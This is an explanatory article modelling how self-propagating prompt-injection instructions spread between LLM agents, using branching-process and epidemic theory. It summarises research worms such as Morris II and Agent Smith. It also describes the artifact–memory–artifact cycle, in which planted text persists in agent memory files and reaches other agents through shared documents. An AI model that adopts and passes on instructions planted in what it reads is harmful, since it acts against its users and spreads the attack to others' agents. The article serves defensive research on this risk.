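# Branching process models of instructions that spread between LLM agents

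## How an instruction can pass from one agent to another

A self-propagating instruction is text that leads an AI agent reading it to pass it on, verbatim or in substance, to other agents. It can travel in an email, a report, a chat message or a page on a public wiki. Since 2024, researchers have built such instructions in laboratories and measured how far they spread. They describe the spread using methods from epidemiology, particularly the theory of branching processes, whose mathematics is old and fairly simple. They start with one case and use the number of new cases each case causes to work out whether the chain will grow or die out.

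### Agents, context and memory

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text by predicting the next fragment, or token, from all the text so far. An agent is an LLM with some memory and with tools for acting, such as email or file editing. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, describe agents as working in a loop of planning, acting through tools and reading the results; agents in a group also send each other messages and delegate work.

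At any given moment, a model works only from its context, which includes the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the user's request, the documents the agent has opened and the results of its own actions. The context has a limited size and usually ends with the session. Developers get around this by having agents save notes outside the context, one of the techniques described in The Decoder's *Anthropic claims context engineering beats prompt engineering when managing AI agents*. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents modelled on OpenClaw, a popular program for running personal assistants. Each agent kept notes in a text file called MEMORY.md, and the contents of a second file, SOUL.md, went straight into its system prompt. The researchers wiped the chat between sessions, so only files carried anything over. Whatever such an agent writes to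 these files in one session comes back in the next as its own notes, or even as part of its system prompt.

Prompt injection is the weakness that lets outside text give instructions to an agent. Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence prompt injection* distinguishes a direct form, where the attacker types the instruction into the chat, from an indirect form, where the instruction is in a web page, document, email or support ticket that the model has to read. Instructions spread between agents through the indirect form.

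A model can follow an instruction in somebody else's document because the system prompt, the request and the document all arrive as one stream of tokens. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), contrasts this with databases, where programmers can use parameterised queries to guarantee that the engine never interprets a user's input as a command. Language models have no such partition, and the post concludes that developers may never fully mitigate prompt injection. Diana Kelley of Noma Security also says in Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025) that, depending on how an application assembles its prompt, the model may treat a document's content as something to execute.

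Training makes models less likely to follow injected instructions. In 2026 OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and reported a sixfold drop in failures on its hardest direct-injection benchmark. Some failures remain, and an instruction can keep spreading even if its chance of success at each hand-off is fairly low, as long as there are enough hand-offs.

### One slogan, followed through the cycle

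In a harmless hypothetical example, someone slips a paragraph into a supplier's report with a request that every report end with the slogan "Good work takes time" and repeat the request.

Priya, who works in purchasing, asks her agent to summarise a supplier's report. One paragraph of the report asks that reports end with a slogan and include the request itself. The agent reads this along with the delivery figures and notes in its memory that reports should end with the slogan and the request. The session ends and its context is lost. A week later, Priya asks for an unrelated memo on warehouse costs. Her agent consults its memory, drafts the memo, and adds the slogan and the request at the bottom. Priya sends the memo to Tomas in finance, who asks his own agent to pull out the numbers. His agent reads the request even though the two agents have never exchanged a message, and the process repeats.

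The supplier's report is the seed here, and both the report and the memo are carriers, or things that hold the instruction. Tomas's uninfected agent has an encounter when it reads the memo, and conversion is the probability that the encounter infects it. Each step of transmission is a hop. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tests this route in simulated workplaces and calls it the artifact–memory–artifact cycle, where an artifact is any file that people share.

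The slogan's journey can end in a good many places:

- Nobody asks an agent to open the report, so there is no encounter.
- The agent treats the paragraph as part of the report's content, to summarise or leave out.
- The agent goes along with the request during the session but saves nothing, and the request vanishes with the context.
- The agent condenses the note as it saves it, keeping the slogan and dropping the request to repeat it.
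- Priya never asks for another document, or her agent writes one without applying the note.
- The memo carries a garbled version that the next agent does not act on.
- Priya spots an odd line at the bottom of her memo and deletes it.
- Tomas reads the memo himself.

An instruction has to get past all of these at every hop, each time with a different agent, user and task, which is much harder than tricking one agent once. A low rate of spread therefore does not have to come from resistant agents. In the simulated workplaces, agents that read a carrier usually adopted the goal, but they did not read one very often.

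### The channels

Most of these breaks depend on the type of channel carrying the instruction. Channels differ in who reads them and how long they keep the text available.

| Channel | Who reads it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Email | The recipients' agents, and the same agents again if they search old mail when drafting replies | Until someone deletes it from the mailbox and from any search index |
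| Shared document | Anyone who receives the file, perhaps months later | As long as copies circulate |
| Direct message | The agent it addresses | One session, unless the recipient saves it |
| Memory file | Normally only the agent that keeps it, session after session | Until someone edits or resets it |
| Public board or wiki | Any agent that finds the page | Until someone removes it |

Unlike the other channels, a memory file preserves an instruction over time, but the instruction needs another channel to reach a different agent. Papadopoulos and colleagues' agents needed direct messages to pass the instruction to the next agent and files to keep it through the wipe.

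Timing can also vary within one channel. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) describe two ways an instruction can spread by email. In passive spread, the text stays in an assistant's database until a later message happens to trigger its retrieval. In active spread, the assistant forwards the text as soon as it processes the email.

Some channels between agents are created unintentionally. Wu and colleagues examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents, where many agents may run side by side on tasks that are supposed to be separate. Under the default settings of one set-up, mini-SWE-agent, two environments that were supposed to be isolated shared a network, and the researchers passed three newly generated markers from one to the other. They supplied the address themselves and used no language model, so they showed that the path was open, but not whether an agent would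 find it.

Harm can also spread among agents without an instruction passing from one to another. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, give the example of a compromised trading agent whose sell orders push down a price. Other agents see the lower price and sell too, each for its own sound reasons. They haven't adopted an instruction, and finding and isolating infected agents would not stop the damage from spreading. In a different case, a thousand agents read the same fake headline on the same morning. The headline reaches many agents in the first hop, but there is no chain unless some of them pass it on.

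### What counts as infected

If Priya's agent had noted only that reports end with the slogan, someone counting slogans would call it infected. But it would never infect another agent, because the request to repeat the slogan would be gone.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* calls an agent goal-infected if its memory preserves the attack's goal, and fully infected if it also preserves enough of the propagation instruction to spread the attack further. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 98% of agents ended up goal-infected and 71% fully infected. The gap arose largely because some agents kept the goal but reworded the propagation instruction. Only fully infected agents sustain a chain of the original instruction, so a forecast of its spread based on the 98% figure would be too high.

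Other researchers define infection differently, sometimes using more than one definition in the same paper. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran a small team of coding agents in which a second model scored each agent's final memory file from 0 to 3. Only a 3, meaning clear advocacy of the planted idea, counted as infection. This tests belief, so an agent could count as infected without having told any other agent about the idea. They also ran chains of brief meetings between pairs of agents. When studying how an idea changes along these chains, they counted an agent as infected if its files held content likely to spread further, whether or not the original idea had survived. Both definitions are reasonable for their purposes, but the infection rates they produce are not interchangeable.

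Wu and colleagues tested whether an agent carries out a prohibited operation after inheriting another agent's unsafe work in progress. Across four model configurations, agents did something harmful in 0 to 5% of normal tasks and in 40 to 95% of runs that began with the inherited work. So an agent that rarely originates a bad plan may still readily adopt one, and a chain can start from one agent's rare lapse, without an attacker. The test covered one hand-over, using unsafe work that the researchers generated for the purpose. It provides considerable evidence about susceptibility but doesn't show whether those agents would have passed the plan on.

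### Where the epidemic analogy fits, and where it strains

The basic elements of an epidemic model apply well to agents. There is a first case, some contacts transmit the instruction, and cases can recover. An agent, like a person, can be exposed without becoming infected. Wu and colleagues also allow for recovery without lasting immunity, so an agent that corrects itself can be infected by the same instruction again, as people can with colds.

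Pathogens mutate, but an instruction may change every time it is passed on, since each agent tends to put it in its own words. Papadopoulos and colleagues call this the "telephone" effect. One of their planted ideas began as a case for American dominance and, some hops later, had become a framework about the agents' dependence on the Linux machines they ran on. In other chains, the original ideology faded while the infection rate held steady. A model that only counts cases can describe the spread in such a chain accurately, but it doesn't show that later agents are passing on a different idea.

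Carriers can also persist after the infection that produced them has been cleared. Resetting the memory of Priya's agent does not remove the memo from Tomas's inbox, where it can still infect his agent, or reinfect hers if he sends it back for comments. Contaminated water is similar, since treating patients does not remove the pathogen from the well. Simple models in which a recovered case stops transmitting omit this later spread.

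In the *Share-Borne AI Virus* workplaces, each agent reads and writes only when its user has a task for it, so the order of people's work determines which agents can infect which others. A chain of infection can stall for a long time, then resume when someone opens an old file. Agents are also far more alike than people are. Of the 15 trading-agent designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed, 12 run on the same family of models. Text that works on one agent in such a population will probably work on the next, which removes some of the natural variation that slows a disease.

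### Older worms and the older theory

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The Morris worm of 1988, as Wang and Saxena recount, got in through a memory bug, a debugging feature in mail software and weak passwords. Fixing a bug like that protects the machine from then on. A self-propagating instruction doesn't need a bug, because it works through instruction following, which is what makes an agent useful. Wang and Saxena therefore argue that no patch removes the vulnerability and that defences only lower the success rate at each hop. A code worm also runs its own copying routine, whereas a self-propagating instruction needs a model to write the text out again. Cohen and colleagues describe an ordinary prompt as code that makes a model produce data, and a self-replicating one as code that makes it produce more code. This difference in copying is less clear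 when agents can program, since some of Papadopoulos and colleagues' infected coding agents wrote scripts to spread the text to other files.

The theory came from viruses on personal computers. Fred Cohen (1987) had described a virus as a program that could attach itself to other programs and make them viruses too. In 1991 Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM modelled the spread as an epidemic on a directed graph, a network whose links run one way. They showed that an infection persists only above a threshold, which depends on how often machines make contact and how quickly people clean them. Their *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) compared the model with records of real incidents. Only a small fraction of known viruses appeared in those records, partly because many fell below the threshold.

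*Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) reduces the model to two rates. The birth rate is the daily chance that an infected machine has an infectious contact with another, and the death rate is the daily chance that somebody finds and removes the infection. If the death rate is higher, the virus reaches a few machines and goes extinct. If the birth rate is higher, the virus may still die out early; otherwise the number of infected machines rises and then levels off. The rise can be slow, even roughly linear, when people share software mostly within small circles. However, Physics World's *Internet aids the spread of computer viruses* reports that in 2001 Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani compared the Internet with human social networks and found that the Internet lacks the epidemic threshold that limits disease.

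Three studies in 2024 extended this history to language-model agents. *Agent Smith* put one doctored image into the memory of one agent in a simulated population of up to a million, and chats between pairs of agents spread it to almost all of them. Cohen and colleagues spread a piece of text between email assistants and called it Morris II, after the Morris worm, because Cornell students had written both. *Prompt Infection* spread text in a similar way between agents working together in a single system.

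## The theory: when a chain dies out and when it grows

The theory started as a way to study how surnames die out. In 1873 Francis Galton asked readers of *The Educational Times* how many surnames would disappear in a nation where each man has no surviving sons with one probability, one son with another, and so on up to five. Henry Watson sent in a solution, and mathematicians now call the model the Galton–Watson process, although Irénée-Jules Bienaymé had published the correct answer in 1845. Physicists later used the model for neutrons in a chain reaction, and epidemiologists use it for the first cases of an outbreak. For self-propagating instructions, each man corresponds to an infected agent, and his sons correspond to the agents it directly infects.

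### Expected numbers at each hop

The process starts with one infected agent at hop 0. That agent directly infects a random number of others, which make up hop 1. Each of those infects a random number in turn, and so on. The model assumes that these numbers are independent and all come from the same distribution, called the offspring distribution.

Write p₀ for the probability that an infected agent infects nobody, p₁ for the probability that it infects exactly one other, and so on. The reproduction number is the mean:

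R = p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + …

Each hop has, on average, R times as many infected agents as the hop before it. The chain starts with one infected agent, so the expected number at hop n is Rⁿ. At hop 10, this is about 0.1 if R = 0.8 and about 58 if R = 1.5.

Few chains look like that average. Even with R = 1.5, a good share of chains have died out by hop 10, so the rest must average more than 58. Describing the spread therefore takes both the average and the probability that the chain dies out.

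### The extinction probability

Suppose the first agent infects exactly two others. The whole chain dies out only if both of their chains do. Each of those is a fresh copy of the original process, so each dies out with probability z, and both do with probability z². If the first agent infects three others the probability is z³, and if it infects nobody the chain is already over. Weighting each case by how likely it is gives

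z = p₀ + p₁z + p₂z² + p₃z³ + …

The right-hand side is the generating function of the offspring distribution, G(x) = p₀ + p₁x + p₂x² + …, evaluated at x = z, so the equation is z = G(z). Miller (2018), in *A primer on the use of probability generating functions*, warns that the name is confusing. The function's coefficients are probabilities, but its value at a given x is not generally the probability of anything in particular.

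The equation usually has more than one solution. One is always z = 1, because the probabilities add up to 1 and so G(1) = 1. Galton and Watson published the conclusion that every surname dies out, which is wrong whenever the equation has a smaller solution.

If each agent infects nobody with probability 0.3, one other with probability 0.2 and two others with probability 0.5, then R = 1.2. The equation is z = 0.3 + 0.2z + 0.5z², and its solutions are 0.6 and 1. The extinction probability is 0.6, which follows from the probability that the chain is over by each hop. The chain is over by hop 1 with probability p₀, or 0.3. It is over by hop 2 if every agent at hop 1 infects nobody, which has probability G(0.3) = 0.405. Applying G again gives 0.46 for hop 3 and 0.50 for hop 4. These probabilities keep rising towards 0.6 but can't pass it, because G(x) increases with x and G(0.6) = 0.6. The extinction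 probability is always the smallest solution between 0 and 1.

The same calculation gives hop survival, S(h), which is 1 minus the value reached by starting at 0 and applying G h times. In this example, S(1) is 0.70, S(2) is about 0.60, and S(h) levels off at 0.40 as h grows.

### Why the threshold is at R = 1

If R is below 1, the chain dies out with probability 1. The expected number of infected agents at hop n is Rⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. The probability that hop n has at least one infected agent can't be higher than this expected number, so it also shrinks to zero.

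The general argument uses the graph of G(x) for x between 0 and 1. The solutions of z = G(z) are the values of x where this curve meets the diagonal y = x. The curve starts at height p₀ at x = 0 and ends at height 1 at x = 1, where it meets the diagonal. It never bends downwards, and its slope at x = 1 is R.

If R is at most 1, the curve is no steeper than the diagonal at that corner. Since it is flatter everywhere to the left, it must lie above the diagonal until then, so the two meet only at z = 1 and extinction is certain. If R is more than 1, the curve is steeper than the diagonal at the corner, so it lies below the diagonal just before it. Since the curve starts at p₀, on or above the diagonal, it must also meet the diagonal further left. That point is z, and it is less than 1. The chain may still die out, but it may also grow without limit.

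The one exception is an agent that always infects exactly one other. Then R = 1, but G(x) = x, so the curve lies along the diagonal and the chain never ends. This case matters when agents are arranged in a line and each can pass the instruction to at most one successor. If the probability of conversion is 0.9 at every meeting, R is 0.9 and the chain reaches hop 10 with probability 0.9¹⁰, about 35%. The chain must eventually end unless conversion is perfect, and R can't exceed 1 however contagious the text is. The same text could spread widely if each agent had several successors.

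When R = 1, every chain eventually dies out unless each agent infects exactly one other, yet the expected number infected is still 1 at every hop. The average stays at 1 because the few chains that survive to a late hop are large. Miller gives the general rule that, among chains still going at hop n, the average number infected at that hop is Rⁿ divided by the share of chains still going.

### How large a chain gets before it dies

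Below the threshold, the expected total number of infected agents, counting the first, is the sum over all hops:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

If each agent passes the instruction to R others on average, and R is below 1, a chain that starts with one agent reaches an average of 1/(1 − R) agents, including the first. This average is 2 when R = 0.5, 5 when R = 0.8 and 20 when R = 0.95. Close to the threshold of R = 1, a small error in R makes a large difference to the forecast.

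The typical chain is smaller than the mean. Offspring numbers follow a Poisson distribution when infections happen independently and every infected agent has the same expected number of offspring. In that case, at R = 0.8, about 45% of chains never get beyond the first agent, and about 61% stop at one or two agents. A minority of long chains raises the mean to 5, and the standard deviation is 10.

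Above the threshold, the expected total is infinite in the model because some chains never end. But the chains that do end are small. With Poisson offspring and R = 1.5, they infect fewer than three agents on average, including the first. A handful of short chains is therefore weak evidence that R is below 1. Miller gives a method for inferring the offspring distribution from many observed outbreak sizes, which works because different distributions produce different mixtures of small and large outbreaks.

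### Uneven transmission

Two instructions with the same R can have very different prospects. Epidemiologists usually describe the difference with the negative binomial distribution, which has a mean R and a dispersion k. One way to picture it is that each infected agent first gets its own expected number of infections, high for some and close to zero for most, and the actual number then varies around that. The variance is R + R²/k, so a smaller k means more uneven transmission. As k gets very large, the distribution becomes Poisson. The generating function is

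G(x) = (1 + (R/k)(1 − x))^(−k)

and setting z = G(z) gives the extinction probability as before, usually by trying numbers on a computer.

In 2005 Lloyd-Smith and colleagues estimated k at 0.16 for SARS. *Superspreading of SARS-CoV-2*, a meta-analysis of 9,591 index cases, estimated k at 0.27 for COVID-19. Two-thirds of those people infected nobody, and 3% infected more than five others. The fitted distribution implies that the most infectious 17% would cause 80% of new cases.

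The table holds R at 1.5 and changes only the unevenness. The expected number infected at hop 5 is 7.6 in every row.

| Offspring distribution | Infects nobody | Extinction probability z | Chains still going at hop 5 | Mean infected at hop 5, if still going |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 22% | 0.42 | 61% | 13 |
| Negative binomial, k = 1 | 40% | 0.67 | 37% | 21 |
| Negative binomial, k = 0.27 | 60% | 0.85 | 18% | 42 |
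| Negative binomial, k = 0.16 | 69% | 0.90 | 12% | 62 |

At k = 0.16, nine in ten chains die out even though R is well above 1. The first agent probably infects no others, and any agent it does infect probably infects none either. To survive, a chain has to reach one of the few agents that infect many others early on, after which it grows explosively. An organisation that introduced such an instruction once and saw it disappear would be wrong to conclude that it is harmless.

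Unevenness doesn't change the threshold, so extinction is certain at R = 0.8 whatever k is. But it does make the chains that die out vary more in size. *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* points out that large outbreaks can happen with R0 below 1 when transmission varies between individuals. At R = 0.8, changing from Poisson offspring to k = 0.16 leaves the mean total chain size at 5 but raises the standard deviation from 10 to about 24.

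### Several seeds

All of this assumes one infected agent at the start. With m of them, the outbreak dies out only if all m chains do, which has probability zᵐ if the chains are independent. This follows from a more general property of generating functions, which Newman's *The spread of epidemic disease on networks* calls "powers". The generating function for the sum of m independent draws is the generating function for one draw raised to the power m.

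With R = 1.5 and Poisson offspring, the chains from ten seeds all die out less than once in a thousand tries. At k = 0.16, they all die out about a third of the time. So an instruction that nearly always dies out from a single seed will probably take hold from ten. Below the threshold, every chain eventually dies out (z = 1, so zᵐ = 1), and extra seeds only add more chains that end.

Independence is a strong assumption for agents. Ten copies of a document sent to ten people in one office will reach many of the same readers. R is also unknown beforehand, and the seeds may share it. If all ten run on the same model and that model happens to ignore the text, all ten fail together, and zᵐ understates the probability that every chain dies out.

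### Saturation, recovery and reinfection

The Galton–Watson process has an unlimited supply of uninfected agents. This is a reasonable approximation for the first few hops in a large population. Later, carriers increasingly reach agents that already have the instruction.

The standard remedy is the SIR model, which sorts a population into susceptible, infected and recovered, and treats recovery as permanent. Let u be the share of agents that are uninfected and susceptible, and i the share that are infected. An infected agent would infect β others a day if everyone else were susceptible, and recovers at a rate of γ a day. Then

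du/dt = −βui

di/dt = βui − γi

At the start, nearly every agent is susceptible, so an infected agent infects β others a day. It stays infected for 1/γ days on average. Brouwer (2022), in *Why the Spectral Radius?*, multiplies the two to get R0 = β/γ, the average number of agents that one infected agent infects. Later, only a share u of an infected agent's contacts are still susceptible, so the average falls to R = R0 × u. Recoveries start to outnumber new infections when u drops below 1/R0. With R0 = 1.5, this happens once a third of the population is no longer susceptible. The same calculation gives the share that would have to be immune beforehand to prevent an outbreak, 1 − 1/R0.

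The epidemic continues after a third of agents have been infected, because those infected at that point go on infecting others for a while. In a fully mixed population with R0 = 1.5, about 58% of agents are eventually infected. This equals 1 minus the extinction probability of 0.42 in the Poisson case, where the share infected and the chance that a single seed starts an epidemic solve the same equation. But with k = 0.16, only about 10% of single seeds start an epidemic, while an epidemic that does start still reaches about 58% of a fully mixed population, as long as agents differ only in how much they transmit.

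R0 has no units of time, so an instruction with a low R0 can still spread quickly. In the SIR model, the number of infected agents at first grows at a rate of γ(R0 − 1), where 1/γ is the average length of an infection. With R0 = 1.5, that is 5% a day if infections last ten days on average and 50% a day if they last one. Growth is faster with the shorter infections because the generation interval is shorter, meaning that each agent infects others sooner.

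SIR poorly describes an agent that someone has reset to its original state, because the agent can pick up the same instruction again. The SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible) returns recovered agents to the susceptible group. Miller notes that the two models are equivalent early in an outbreak, when reinfection is rare, so z and the threshold are the same for both. Later they diverge, and a fully mixed SIS epidemic settles at the level where new infections balance recoveries, which is when R0 × u = 1. With R0 = 1.5, a third of agents are then infected at any one time, though not always the same ones. Infections level off for this reason in Kephart and White's model of computer viruses. In a finite population the infection will eventually die out by chance, but this can take an extremely long time.

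### Different kinds of agent

An email assistant and a coding agent may read different channels, react differently to the same text and write for different audiences. A multi-type branching process gives each kind of agent its own offspring distribution, which describes how many agents of each kind it infects. The extinction probability then depends on whether the chain starts in an email assistant or a coding agent.

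To find the threshold, modellers put the expected numbers into a next-generation matrix. Each entry is the average number of agents of one kind that one infected agent of another kind directly infects. Take a made-up company with equal numbers of the two kinds:

| Directly infected | By one email assistant | By one coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Email assistants | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Coding agents | 1.6 | 0.4 |

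An email assistant infects two other agents on average, and a coding agent infects 0.5. Whichever kind does the infecting, four out of five newly infected agents are coding agents. A newly infected agent therefore infects 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8 others on average, and because this is below one, the instruction dies out. Averaging over all the company's agents gives 1.25, which wrongly suggests that the instruction will spread, because email assistants make up a larger share of the company's agents than of the newly infected ones.

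In general, the mix of infected agents changes from one hop to the next, so this shortcut doesn't work and the matrix has to be multiplied by itself once for each hop. Brouwer shows that the spectral radius, the size of the matrix's largest eigenvalue, determines the long-run result. Repeated multiplication moves the population towards a particular mix of kinds, and from then on each hop multiplies the whole population by the spectral radius. (Some matrices make the mix alternate between hops, but the threshold is the same.) R0 is defined as the spectral radius, which is 0.8 in this example.

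The kinds can also include carriers, such as documents. An infected agent writes documents and a document infects agents, much as people infect mosquitoes and mosquitoes infect people. If each infected agent writes three documents and each document infects half an agent on average, one infected agent leads to 1.5 others. The next-generation matrix gives about 1.22, the square root of 1.5, because it counts agent to document and document to agent as separate steps. The two figures always cross 1 together, but they should not be compared directly because one measures growth over two steps and the other growth per step.

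### Unequal numbers of contacts

In a fully mixed model, any agent can infect any other, but real agents deal mostly with the same few people and files. Newman puts the SIR model on a network where an infection can travel only along links and some members can have many more links than others.

He first combines how often an infected member makes infectious contact, r, with how long it stays infectious, τ. The probability that the infection crosses a given link is then T = 1 − e^(−rτ). Newman calls the average of this the transmissibility. Let c be a member's number of contacts. An outbreak can become an epidemic if T is higher than

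mean of c / (mean of c² − mean of c)

The squares are there because well-connected agents have more links through which to catch an infection and more through which to pass it on. Suppose nine agents in ten have two contacts and the tenth has 22, so the mean is four. If every agent had exactly four contacts, each newly infected agent would have three left to infect besides the one that infected it, and T would need to exceed 1/3. In the unequal network, an agent reached along a random link has twelve others to infect on average, so T only needs to exceed 1/12.

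Newman also gives an example with a smoother distribution, where most members have few links and very few have a large number. The threshold for T is 0.329, which agrees with simulations on networks of 100,000 members. A fully mixed model with the same average amount of transmission gives a threshold of 0.558, so it would predict no epidemic for values of T between 0.329 and 0.558, even though one could occur on the network.

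Having many contacts matters only if an agent transmits to more of them. In one of Newman's variants, the probability of infecting each contact is inversely proportional to the number of contacts, which makes an epidemic impossible on any such network. An assistant that has a thousand addresses but sends one message a day is not necessarily more dangerous than an assistant with ten addresses.

*Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks* (Kenah and Robins, 2007) also corrected an error in Newman's method. Newman treated transmission along each link as independent, but a member that stays infectious for a long time puts all of its contacts at higher risk at the same time. In Kenah and Robins's counterexample, everyone has two contacts. In the extreme case, put in terms of agents, half the infected agents forget the instruction immediately and the other half are certain to infect both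 contacts. Each link transmits half the time, so Newman's method gives a one in four chance that the first agent infects nobody, when the true chance is one in two. Kenah and Robins confirmed Newman's threshold, his mean outbreak size below it and his final size of an epidemic. But his distribution of outbreak sizes and his probability of an epidemic are wrong whenever infectious periods vary, as they surely do among agents.

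The most extreme networks have a few members with enormous numbers of contacts. *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, by Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, tries to explain why many of the 814 computer viruses in a set of records persisted for months, with typical lifetimes of around 14 months for some types, yet infected only a tiny share of machines. In a standard SIS model, every one of those viruses would need a spreading rate just above the threshold, which is hard to believe. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani ran the model on a scale-free network, where the share of members with c contacts falls off as a power of c, slowly enough that the mean of c² grows without limit as the network grows. The threshold disappeared, so an infection could persist at any spreading rate, but at low rates it reached very few members. By their approximation, halving the rate from 0.1 to 0.05 would cut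 the infected share from about 7% to about 0.3%.

This result does not apply to every network. A companion paper by Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, recovers the usual threshold when nodes with very many contacts are exponentially rare. *Epidemic dynamics on complex networks*, a review, credits May and Lloyd with pointing out that any finite scale-free network also has a threshold. An organisation has a finite number of agents, so a threshold exists, though hubs such as a company-wide mailing list may make it very low.

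Reinfection can matter even on less extreme networks. In *Contact processes on random graphs with power law degree distributions*, Chatterjee and Durrett (2009) proved that the SIS type of model has a threshold of zero on networks where the share of nodes with k contacts falls off faster, as k^-a with a greater than 3. Approximate calculations had suggested a positive threshold, which the SIR model does have on these networks. The intuition is that a hub infects many neighbours, and after it recovers one of them infects it again, so the hub and its neighbours keep the infection alive. A reset assistant that gets its own old memo back from a colleague is in the same position as the hub.

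Network models mostly assume that links run both ways. *The structure and function of complex networks* observes that computer viruses normally spread over directed networks, unlike most human diseases. Many channels between agents are also directed. For example, an agent may be able to read a wiki without writing to it. An agent that never writes anything can pick up many instructions but won't spread them, so the agents that matter most for spread are those that both read and write a lot.

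Hubs also change the course of an epidemic. In *Tracking dynamics of superspreading through contacts, exposures, and transmissions*, Freedman, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) followed SIR epidemics on fixed networks, including simulations with a million members. Infection reaches the well-connected members first, and they recover first. Infected members' average number of contacts peaks in less than half the time it takes the epidemic to peak, so an estimate of R from the first few hops may be too high for the later ones.

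For the same reason, a given R0 can lead to a smaller epidemic if contacts are unequal. Murray Kearney, Davis and Keeling (2026), in *A Machine Learning Framework for Constructing Heterogeneous Contact Networks*, built networks of 100,000 people from social contact surveys and found this effect in most of them. They also estimated k from the simulated outbreaks. On a network from early 2022, k was 0.07 if every contact was equally infectious and 0.55 if longer contacts transmitted more, with the same surveyed contacts in both cases. So k isn't a fixed property of a pathogen, and there is no reason to expect a text to have the same k in every organisation.

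### The factors of R

Brouwer repeats a helpful way to remember what goes into R0: duration, opportunity, transmission probability and susceptibility. For agents, the last two are hard to separate, because whether a text works depends on both the text and the model reading it. Conversion covers both. This leaves

R = encounters per day × days infectious × conversion

where the first two factors multiply to give encounters per infected agent. If an infected agent's carriers get half an encounter a day for ten days, and conversion is 0.2, then R is 1. Projections such as AgentWorm's begin with success rates measured in tests, while other researchers estimate R and k from logs of what agents did.

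R can be small even when one of its factors is large. In the simulated workplaces of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, conversion was high but encounters were scarce. An instruction that nearly every agent ignores could have a higher R if it were on a page that thousands of agents read.

An agent's days infectious include the time its carriers are still in circulation, even if the agent has recovered. Suppose an infected agent writes two memos and is then reset. If three uninfected agents eventually read each memo, and each reading has a 0.2 chance of converting the reader, R is 2 × 3 × 0.2 = 1.2. Resetting the agent sooner lowers R only if it stops the agent from writing a memo.

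When agents interact in rounds, the number of encounters per infected agent is the contacts per cycle, d, times the number of cycles the agent stays infectious. This works if the contacts are new each time. If an agent meets the same four colleagues in each of ten rounds, and each encounter has a 0.2 probability of conversion, multiplying gives 4 × 10 × 0.2 = 8 infections among four colleagues, which is impossible. Newman's formula for discrete time steps avoids this. Each colleague escapes all ten rounds with probability 0.8¹⁰, about 0.11, so the agent infects about 3.6 of them on average. The formula still treats the rounds as independent attempts, although an agent that has ignored a text nine times may well ignore it the tenth time too.

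Multiplying averages also assumes that the factors are unrelated across agents. Suppose half of the agents reach four others and keep the instruction long enough to pass it on, while the other half reach nobody and forget it at once. The average reach is 2 and the average chance of keeping the instruction is one half, so if conversion is perfect, the product is 1. The actual mean is 2, because the agents that reach others are also the ones that keep the instruction.

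## Projections from measured success rates

One way to forecast an outbreak is to measure the conversion rate in a laboratory, assume how often agents meet, and put both numbers into a population equation. Even when the measured conversion rate is reliable, the forecast can still depend mostly on the assumed contact rate. Researchers first applied this approach to simulated agents that chatted in random pairs, and later to a personal-assistant program with tens of thousands of users.

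### Agents in random pairs

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) studied multimodal agents, which take in images as well as text. Each agent kept a short chat history and an album of images. In every round, the researchers randomly split the agents into questioners and answerers and paired them. The questioner picked an image from its album and sent it to its partner with a question, and the partner answered and saved the image. A doctored image spread because agents that had it kept picking it. Albums had a fixed size and dropped their oldest image when full, so an agent could recover by collecting enough newer images.

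Let i be the share of agents that hold the doctored image. Let β be the probability that a questioner with the image infects a partner without it, so β here refers to a single chat and not to a day. Let γ be the probability that an infected agent recovers in a given round. There are half as many pairs as agents. In a share i(1 − i) of the pairs, the questioner has the image and the answerer doesn't, which gives

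di/dt = βi(1 − i)/2 − γi

If β is at most 2γ, the outbreak dies out. If β is higher, the infected share settles at 1 − 2γ/β, whatever share it started from. The factor of 2 appears because an infected agent asks the questions in only half of its rounds. It infects β/2 others per round for an average of 1/γ rounds, so R0 = β/(2γ), and the outbreak dies out under the usual condition that R0 is at most 1. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, for example, R0 is 4 and the infected share settles at three-quarters.

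The time an outbreak takes grows only with the logarithm of the population. If the image is perfectly contagious and no agent recovers, Gu and colleagues calculate that infecting a billion agents takes about 14 more rounds than infecting a million. Their original round-by-round equation, in which the number infected initially grows by half each round, gives 17.

In the simulations, an agent counted as infected if it produced a chosen harmful sentence word for word. In a population of 256 with one seed, 23% of agents had done so at least once by round 8 and 94% by round 16. Prompts that encouraged more varied conversation lowered these shares slightly, to 17% and 89%. Shrinking the agents' image albums from ten images to two, which speeds up recovery, cut the share infected at round 16 from 78% to 54%. Infection still passed 90%, but about five rounds later than with the larger albums.

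The largest run had a million agents, and almost all of them were infected before round 32. To save computing, that run started with the image in 1,024 albums. With so many starting copies, the outbreak had almost no chance of dying out early, so the run shows how an established outbreak grows in a large population. The evidence that one infected agent is enough to start an outbreak comes from the smaller runs.

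Some outbreaks failed when the researchers altered the image less. The image still spread from album to album, but agents that held it often produced something close to the target sentence rather than an exact match. Counting exact matches therefore missed agents that could still infect others.

The equation fitted the simulations well, but this is a weak test of the assumption that agents meet at random, since the researchers paired them that way. The results also do not carry over directly to written instructions, because a text prompt that Gu and colleagues tried in the same set-up infected no agents.

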